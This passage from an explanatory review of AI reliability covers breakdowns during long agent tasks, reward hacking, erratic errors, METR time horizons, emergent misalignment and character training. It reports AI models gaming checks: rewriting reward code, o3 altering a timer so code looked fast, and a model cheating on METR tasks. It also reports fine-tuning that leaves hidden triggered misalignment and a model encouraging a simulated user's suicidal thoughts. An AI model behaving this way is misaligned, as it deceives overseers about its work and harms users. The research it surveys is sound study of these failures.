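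Two results did differ from the forecasts. In the original experiment, GPT-4's score had also fallen after a neutral text, a vacuum-cleaner manual, but the researchers did not see this fall when they repeated the experiment on newer models. In those new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercises than any of the forecasting models had predicted. The researchers suggest examining that model's internals to find out why.

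The test is part of a wider audit of 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Schulz and Scheuber ask three questions of each study. First, did the machine change because of what happened to it? Researchers can check this by comparing it with an identical copy that did not have the experience. Second, could anything other than a process shared with people explain the change? Third, does the change fit one theory of the condition in humans better than its rivals?

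Their example for the last question is learned helplessness. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs uncontrollable electric shocks. Many of the dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The usual explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. But passivity might instead be an animal's normal response to prolonged shock, which it overcomes only by learning that it has control. Both theories predict the same behaviour, so decades of similar experiments could not show which was right.

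Researchers finally separated the theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end their shocks. If helplessness is learned, these rats should not have become passive, because they had control throughout. A day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the theory that passivity is the initial response and the brain must learn to suppress it. Schulz and Scheuber want comparable experiments on machines, in which rival theories predict different results.

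None of the 43 studies passed all three parts of the audit. Eleven fully met the first requirement and 25 partly met it. Most compared the machine with an identical copy, but most recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output, which doesn't show what had changed in the machine. No study of a model trained on text ran a test to rule out that the model was extrapolating from that text. In 13 studies, the data supported an explanation other than a process shared with humans. Only three studies compared rival theories of a human condition, none conclusively.

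Claude Opus 5.5 coded the studies behind these counts, and GPT-6 Astra checked the coding independently. Their classifications matched for 41 of the 43 studies, but no human coder has checked the results. The forecasting test covers only one published experiment. One of the 43 studies is Schulz's own, although it was treated like the others and did not pass either.

The audit tests whether a machine can serve as a model of a human illness, which is a stricter requirement than behaving irrationally. A chatbot that loses 100 dollars because it extrapolates from text about gamblers still loses the money. Extrapolation from text is therefore a good objection to calling the chatbot ill, but it is also one way machines might come to behave like us. The objection is much more serious for the anxiety studies, which mostly measured what the models wrote about themselves.

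The audit also includes programs never trained on text. Some of these learn by trial and error, and their own experience can impair them. In one study, programs that relied too heavily on their earliest experiences learned the rest of their task worse than identical programs with ordinary training. In another, programs trapped among punishing outcomes stopped acting, although that study compared them with programs of a different design. Neither fault can come from evolution or human writing.

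### Breakdowns during ordinary work

Models can also behave oddly during long tasks, even when nobody is trying to provoke it. In 2025, the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock and paying a fee of 2 dollars a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in most attempts. In one attempt, however, it wrongly concluded that its stock had arrived, failed to make sales and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

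Every model that Andon Labs tested went badly wrong in some attempts and rarely recovered. The failures often began with a small mistake that the model then built on. They did not seem to happen because the model had run out of room for its record of earlier events.

Anthropic ran a similar trial with a real shop in its San Francisco office the same year. Claude's promise to deliver products in a blazer and tie came from this trial. The episode began the day before the promise, when Claude described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claude responded with annoyance and threatened to find another supplier. After staff questioned its claim to be a person, it tried to contact the company's security team. It then noticed the date was 1 April, explained the episode to itself as an April Fool's joke, and went back to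 work. Anthropic could not say exactly why the episode began or ended.

Gemini's failures have looked more like despair. In the summer of 2025, users posted examples in which it failed to fix some code and then called itself a disgrace, repeating the phrase dozens of times. A Google product manager described the problem as an infinite looping bug. That explanation is plausible, because a model that has written the same sentence ten times is likely to write it again, whereas human despair doesn't usually come from rereading one's own words.

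Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a case that resembles a compulsion more closely. During training, the model worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 24 but kept writing 48. Its reasoning repeatedly identified the mistake and became more and more frantic, but it still gave 48 as its answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded 48 even though the model's reasoning led to 24. This conflict is about as near as a program has come to Tooby's conflict on the cliff.

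A single case can prove that a failure is possible, and sometimes it suggests a cause that researchers can test. It cannot show how common the failure is, because people post the strangest conversations, and even a very rare failure will produce many examples. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 ended in a loop of self-criticism, there would be 1,000 such conversations every day. A single case also cannot show that a model is more fragile than a person unless there is a comparable record of people doing the same job for the same length of time.

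### Cheating for a reward

Reward hacking is the best candidate for a compulsion specific to machines and not derived from human phobias or addictions. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks in which they could earn the reward without doing the work. Early tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded more serious cheating. The researchers then gave the models access to a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. Schulz and Scheuber note that the models rewrote this code rarely but measurably.

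Denison's team counted 45 such cases in 32,768 attempts, about 0.14 per cent. A model trained only to be helpful never did it in 100,000 attempts. Nobody had trained the models to rewrite their reward, so they had gone from cheating at easier opportunities to cheating at a new one. Rewriting the reward is a small-scale version of the wireheading Sotala describes, but the models did it far too rarely to call it an addiction. Schulz and Scheuber class the result as untested because Denison's team did not check whether an untrained model would do the same after reading a description of the training.

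Cheating also happens outside experiments designed to produce it. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Asked to make a program run faster, o3 altered the timer so that the program would always appear fast. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this sort of behaviour, its answer was no in all ten attempts.

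Whether this was irrational depends on what o3 was trying to do, as with other reward hacking. Its answer to METR's question shows only that it could recognise what users want, not what it was trying to do.

Experimenters test for habit in rats by spoiling the cheese that a rat has learned to earn. Schulz and Scheuber describe a version of this test for machines, which nobody has yet run. Researchers would train a program to earn a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the program kept responding. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer, because a habit should grow stronger with practice. They would also test whether the program could still match each response to its reward, and try to disable whatever part of it linked the situation directly to the response.

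Researchers could use the same method to study cheating. They could tell a model that nobody will score its work and that only a correct program is of any use. A model that cheats to score well should then stop. If a model still altered the timer, its cheating would no longer serve even the goal that training gave it, and the comparison with a compulsion would be much harder to dismiss.

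## Do failures become more or less erratic as models improve?

Newer models fail less often at tasks of the same length, but their remaining failures have not clearly become more predictable. On long, difficult tasks, a model often fails in a different way on each attempt. The gap between what models can sometimes do and what they can do reliably is about as wide as it was, even though both have grown quickly.

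### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He was questioning the assumption, behind stories like that of the paper-clip machine, that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal with perfect consistency. People are the cleverest animals we know of, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans. Complex systems are also harder to control than simple ones, so he expects it to be harder to make a more intelligent system serve one goal in everything it does. Omohundro expected the opposite, because a capable machine would have a reason to remove its own inconsistencies.

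Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machines alike, the more intelligent one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it.

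The raters also judged machines to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that this may be because evolution preserves extra intelligence only if an animal uses it to survive and reproduce. If he is right, evolution makes minds more coherent, and machines lack that advantage. However, he warns that comparisons between such different things are unreliable. One rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual because organisations are made up of people.

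The survey measured opinions, and the raters often disagreed about coherence. Their instructions described it in several ways, including how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Critics pointed out that the first description favours simple things. Sohl-Dickstein's own example of a very coherent machine with little intelligence was a thermostat. One goal explains everything it does, but it will go on heating a room with the window open. A rat's behaviour is harder to explain with one goal because it does more things in more places, even if it serves its own ends better. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that crows may only seem less coherent than sea anemones because we understand fewer of their actions.

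Another critic objected to the list of organisations because an organisation probably has to be either clever or well coordinated to become well known. Among well-known organisations, the less clever ones will therefore tend to be better coordinated, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally.

### Measuring how erratic errors are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the theory on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, how widely its answers scatter around that average.

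error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The score for a set of tasks is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

If a model passes a task (scoring 1) on a share *p* of its attempts and fails (scoring 0) on the rest, its average score is *p*, so its bias is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Two models that are both right half the time can therefore differ in error-incoherence. One model might always pass one task and always fail another. Its bias² is 1 on the second task and it has no variance on either, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another model might pass each task half the time. Its bias² and variance are both 0.25 on each task. Across the two tasks, variance contributes 0.5 of a total error of 1, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

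On a single task of this kind, error-incoherence is *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which equals *p*. A model that passes 99 per cent of its attempts therefore scores 0.99, because its rare failures are all lapses on a task it can do. The table compares this score with Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistent outcomes, (2*p* − 1)², for a model with the same success rate on every task.

| Success rate on every task | Error | Error-incoherence | Consistency of outcomes |
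|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

As the success rate rises from 50 to 99 per cent, the model becomes much more consistent, but its few remaining errors become more erratic. A rise in error-incoherence therefore does not by itself mean that a model has become less dependable.

### What the experiments found

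In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about the models' own inclinations, such as whether they would resist being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they counted each automatic check of the code as a pass or a fail, as in the examples above. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities the model assigned to the options.

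The paper's firmest result is that error-incoherence rose with the average length of a model's reasoning about a question, in every kind of task tested. It also rose with the number of actions a model took while repairing software. In one example, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt.

The team compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of small models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

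The result for easy questions may partly reflect mistakes in the test. If an answer key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will be marked wrong every time, and the formula will count this as a consistent error. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the answer keys were right.

They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance. On average they ended up closer to the lowest point, but individual attempts still strayed. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. One critic replied that the small models missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a powerful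 machine would pursue the wrong goal.

Averaging several attempts made errors less erratic. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.25, averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 0.0625 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. This method works for questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's files.

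Users can also set how much reasoning a model may do. Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the main result because a model that can reason for longer can also correct more of its mistakes. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between a model's naturally short and naturally long attempts.

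### Two objections

Some critics objected to the word "incoherence", which usually suggests muddled, contradictory thinking. The measure only compares two sources of error, variance and bias. A system with very low variance and much lower bias would score almost 1, even if it rarely made mistakes. A broken program that gave the same wrong answer to every question would score 0. The measure also differs from consistency of preferences, which Mazeika's team found to be higher in larger models.

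Hägele and colleagues accepted much of this. One of them wrote that the word had caused confusion and that some of the team's writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent machines. They revised the paper and the accompanying article, where they now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They still maintain that making models larger will not by itself make their errors consistent.

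The other objection is that difficulty might explain the link between length and erratic errors, since models reason for longer about harder questions. To control for this, the researchers split each model's attempts at each question by the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were clearly more erratic in the half with more reasoning. The same was true of software repairs with more actions than usual.

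A critic found this unconvincing. A short, plausible argument might lead to only one or two of the four options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, even if the model's reasoning did not get worse. The experiments do not rule this out, and the researchers say they did not investigate the mechanism. The link between long reasoning and erratic errors is well supported for these models, but its cause is unknown.

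If the pattern continues in more capable models, their failures on difficult work will look more like distraction than a phobia. The researchers imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but becomes absorbed in French poetry while the reactor melts down. Erratic errors are easier to detect than consistent ones, because a user who asks twice will often get two different answers. But they are harder to plan around, because every task needs checking.

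### Why long tasks are harder

Small lapses add up over a long task. A program that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it never corrects one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore recommends testing whether a system that acts in the world can recover from its failures, and examining everything it does as well as the final result.

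METR uses time horizons to measure how well models perform long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, though the model usually works several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security.

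Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures in METR's data file on 6 October 2026. The last column divides the first horizon by the second.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
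| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. The file has no 80 per cent horizon for any newer model. METR could not get a reliable 50 per cent horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks.

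If every minute of work carried the same chance of a fatal mistake, the 50 per cent horizon would be about three times the 80 per cent horizon (log 0.5/log 0.8 ≈ 3.1). The real gaps are wider, partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence for the whole group would be only about 0.17, so most of its failures in this range were consistent. A user could learn to avoid the tasks it always failed, but only after trying each several times.

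The other reason is that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A few failures on short tasks make the curve flatter, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper. METR mentions research suggesting that people also fail at trivial tasks, between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts.

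Many jobs need far more than 80 per cent reliability. Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6. On that curve, it would succeed on about 91 per cent of 15-minute tasks, and its 99 per cent horizon would be about 20 seconds. The 20-second estimate depends too heavily on the shape of the curve to be reliable. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

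### Is reliability catching up?

METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same of horizons at higher levels of reliability. The ratio between them is therefore not shrinking, but before long, newer models usually complete tasks that earlier ones completed half the time. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.3 hours. Eight months later, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours.

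Metavert gives METR's current estimate of the 50 per cent horizon's doubling time as 129 days. If the 80 per cent horizon doubles at the same rate and is now one-sixth as long, it will take about 11 months to reach the length of today's 50 per cent horizon.

Rabanser and colleagues report less encouraging results. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks, GAIA, required models to browse the web, use files and reason through several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulated airline customer service. Each model attempted each task five times.

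Over the two years, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Their reliability score averages their consistency, their robustness to faults and rewording, and how well their stated confidence predicted success. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, even though the researchers had turned off the random choice of words wherever the developer allowed it. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change an answer. The models tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order.

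Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from one attempt to the next. This resembles the hot mess theory, but knowing several methods is not a fault if they all work. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that do not, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

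Other parts of reliability did improve. Recent models reported confidence that matched their success rates more closely, especially Claude models. They also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Most performed well when a tool failed, but some still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. On GAIA, the models did not get noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were wrong.

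The consistency score may understate progress, because a model that improved from passing 10 per cent of its attempts at every task to passing 90 per cent would get the same score. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, and just 26 of the customer-service tasks were free of known errors.

Reliability is therefore improving on any given task but is not catching up with capability. A company that uses each new model for the same one-hour job should find that failures become less frequent. If it gives each new model the longest job it can sometimes finish, it should expect about as many failures as before. Rabanser and colleagues note that a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

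## Does narrow training or a fixed character make a model more dependable?

Narrow training usually makes a model better at the task it covers, but it can also change how the model behaves in unrelated conversations. A fixed character makes a model's manner more predictable but doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate, and training for warmth, a popular trait, makes them less accurate.

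### Flawed code and unrelated answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Every answer contained code with a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when people asked it about subjects other than programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

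The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. If each answer had an independent 6 per cent chance of being misaligned, ten such questions would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one misaligned answer.

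Betley's team also trained models on secure code and, separately, on the same flawed code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models misaligned on ordinary questions. Since the second set used identical code, the flaws themselves can't explain the effect. It seems to depend on what the answers imply about the writer's character. Similarly, cheating did less harm to Claude when Anthropic had asked for it.

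The effect is far from universal. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model among those originally studied. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each one twice. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models, both larger than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one run. Larger models may be better at inferring a general character from a few examples. If so, the problem could become more common as models grow.

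### The characters behind the effect

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the misalignment could arise without training on code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set produced broad misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on matching sets of correct advice did not produce broad misalignment.

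They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, 2.1 million in this case. They looked for patterns that had become more active after the bad training and tested each one by strengthening or weakening it. They named the most influential pattern the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other influential patterns involved sarcasm.

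Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters in pre-training, including some who would give bad advice on purpose. Fine-tuning on flawed answers strengthens anything that makes those answers more likely, including a malicious character. This character also has opinions about money, power and other people, which appear in the model's answers when a user asks about something else.

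Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, for giving wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The model still became misaligned, which suggests that it already had a malicious character available and that little guidance was needed to bring it out. One version referred to a "bad boy persona" in its private reasoning.

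*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Models therefore seem to inherit this fault partly from human writing.

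These findings count against the idea that training a model on one task affects only how it does that task. Even when every training example concerns the same task, training adjusts internal settings that the model uses for everything. A formula like Burgess's parole count has no hidden characters that adjusting it could bring out, but a language model trained to write code still has everything it learned from novels and internet forums, including their characters.

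However, the controls show that narrowness alone doesn't cause the misalignment. Models that learned from correct code or correct advice stayed well behaved, so a company that focuses a model on good examples runs much less risk. But it is hard to make sure the examples are good. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, while for code it took three quarters. A firm that trained a model on its old customer-service messages might easily include many careless or misleading ones.

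### How well further training repairs the damage

Wang and colleagues found that they could easily reverse the misalignment by training the insecure-code model further on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1 per cent of its answers were then misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous answer. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, but left it more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. This suggests that training on an unrelated subject mostly suppresses the wider misalignment but leaves the tendency to write insecure code in place.

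Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping the harmful training sooner. They saved copies of each model as it learned to write insecure code, and found that it learned most of the task before it became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task after 8 of the 40 training steps, when its answers to other questions were still normal. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. In the other two, stopping early enough to avoid it kept 75 and 87 per cent.

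The usual tests can miss problems that remain after such repairs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model passed the usual tests. But when they told it to format its answers like Python code, as in the original training, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often. The rate was still only 0.41 per cent, so the later training had removed most of the problem.

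Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid the problem more effectively. Even when 90 per cent of its training examples contained insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 25 per cent of the time with the coding format. That rate was still 22 per cent when only 20 per cent of the examples were bad.

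The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested Betley's control, in which the user had asked for flawed code for a good reason. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples behaved well on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when a note with the question said the answer was for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect. Anthropic's remedy for cheating similarly involved asking the model to cheat during training, so it may also leave some of the problem behind. Dubiński and colleagues found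 that this kind of remedy works better when the model learns from its own answers, which is closer to what Anthropic did, but even then it does not always work completely.

Early stopping may have the same weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein tried to provoke their early-stopped models with hostile prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as a copy trained on secure code, but the large Qwen3 model did about as badly as the copy that completed the harmful training.

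A fault with a trigger is reliable in one sense, because it tends to appear in the same circumstances, so a user who knew about it could avoid it. In practice, nobody is likely to guess that a cooking assistant becomes dangerous on fishing trips, and a developer would discover the fault only by testing questions that resemble the bad examples.

### What specialised training gains

Models with specialised training tend to do well at the task they were trained for. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained only to play a human character in conversation, which general models often do inconsistently. A general model playing a vegetarian might order chicken, or mention a daughter after saying it had no children.

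The researchers had a second model score every line from 0 to 1 for consistency with the character's description, the earlier conversation, or answers to questions about the character, depending on the version. They used these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The specialised model was much more consistent than one that was only instructed to play the character, and more consistent than one fine-tuned on examples.

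Training for one narrow purpose produced this real gain in reliability, but the researchers had chosen to reward consistency. Betley's model also learned its narrow task, but its behaviour outside that task became broadly worse. The benefit of specialised training depends on what the examples or rewards encourage, and on whether anyone checks the behaviour they don't cover.

### How developers give a model a character

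Large AI companies train their models to have particular traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but do not publish all the details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method and used it to give each of three small open models 11 different characters.

Training began with about ten written statements for each character. The humorous character's statements included "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model read the statements and answered a set of questions in character, while the model in training answered the same questions in its usual way. Fine-tuning then made the model in training more likely to give answers like the larger model's and less likely to give answers like its own earlier ones.

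In the last stage, the model generated its own training examples. It wrote 10,000 pieces about itself, including biographies and reflections on its values, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. These added details missing from the original statements. For instance, a model with a relaxed character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

Maiya and colleagues measured the result by how the models behaved, not by how they described themselves. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had chosen. Another model then read its answer and judged which trait it showed. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits using the scoring system for chess players. A trait gained points each time the model chose it over another.

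Training made the models' preferences stronger and more alike. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after they had learned the same characters. The models were also harder to talk out of trained characters than out of characters created with instructions alone. Training had little or no effect on scores in common tests of ability, so a developer can apparently change a small model's manner without making it much less capable.

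A model's style can change without much change in the content of its answers. When Maiya and colleagues asked several versions of one model where to buy steroids, all declined to help. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone.

### Whether the character holds

Many researchers have measured models' characters with personality questionnaires written for people. A person who fills in a good questionnaire twice gets similar scores, so researchers can check a model's consistency by giving it the same questionnaire twice. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, tested seven models twice. Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave fairly similar answers both times, while GPT-4 and Gemini were less consistent.

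Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores varied widely between repeated tests and changed when the researchers reworded the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato and colleagues also found unstable scores, and reordering the questions alone could shift them. But *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of this research, cites work in which GPT-3.5 was almost as stable as people and larger versions of one model gave more dependable scores than smaller ones.

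Stability across situations is a harder test. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured the values that models expressed when playing fictional characters and real people in conversations on different subjects. A character who cared more about tradition than another in a conversation about chess should also have done so in one about grammar. All the models were less stable than people, even though the comparison favoured the models. These models are now old, and the newest ones may do better.

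A model's answers to a questionnaire about itself can also fail to show a change in behavior that observers would notice. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own characters during long conversations with observers' ratings. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the models' own ratings of the most pronounced characters rose by an average of 0.2 points, while the observers' ratings fell by between 2.7 and 4 points, depending on how the researchers had described the character to the model. The models still reported the character they had been given after they had partly stopped acting like it.

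### Drift away from the Assistant

A character may also have a measurable position in a model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and recorded each model's average internal activity in every role and in its normal behaviour as the Assistant. The difference between the Assistant's activity and the average for the other roles is a direction they called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual behaviour as the Assistant.

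Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. During coding and writing tasks, the models stayed close to the Assistant. They moved much further away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. (The user was simulated.)

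The models' "drift" was mostly a reaction to what the user had just said, rather than a gradual loss of character. The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the change from its previous reply. Practical questions and small, well-defined tasks brought out the Assistant character.

This somewhat supports the case for focused machines. A model used only to check spreadsheets will receive few of the messages that draw it out of character. The benefit comes from limiting how people use the model, so it doesn't require narrow training.

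Distance from the Assistant character was moderately correlated with harmful answers but did not determine them. An angel character and a demon character were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant character makes bad behaviour possible, and that the new character determines how the model behaves.

They also tested a way to hold the model in place. If *h* is the model's internal activity at some point, *v* is the Assistant direction and *τ* is the lowest position they want to allow, they replace *h* as follows:

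new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis, if *v* has a length of 1. Suppose the minimum is 5. At position 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the formula changes nothing. At position 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves the model up to 5.

Lu and colleagues tried holding models' characters steady against prompts that tell a model to play someone who would help with something harmful. This reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions. The method made these models safer, but many attacks still worked. For example, if 80 per cent of the prompts had succeeded before, about 32 per cent would still succeed.

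### Warmth and accuracy

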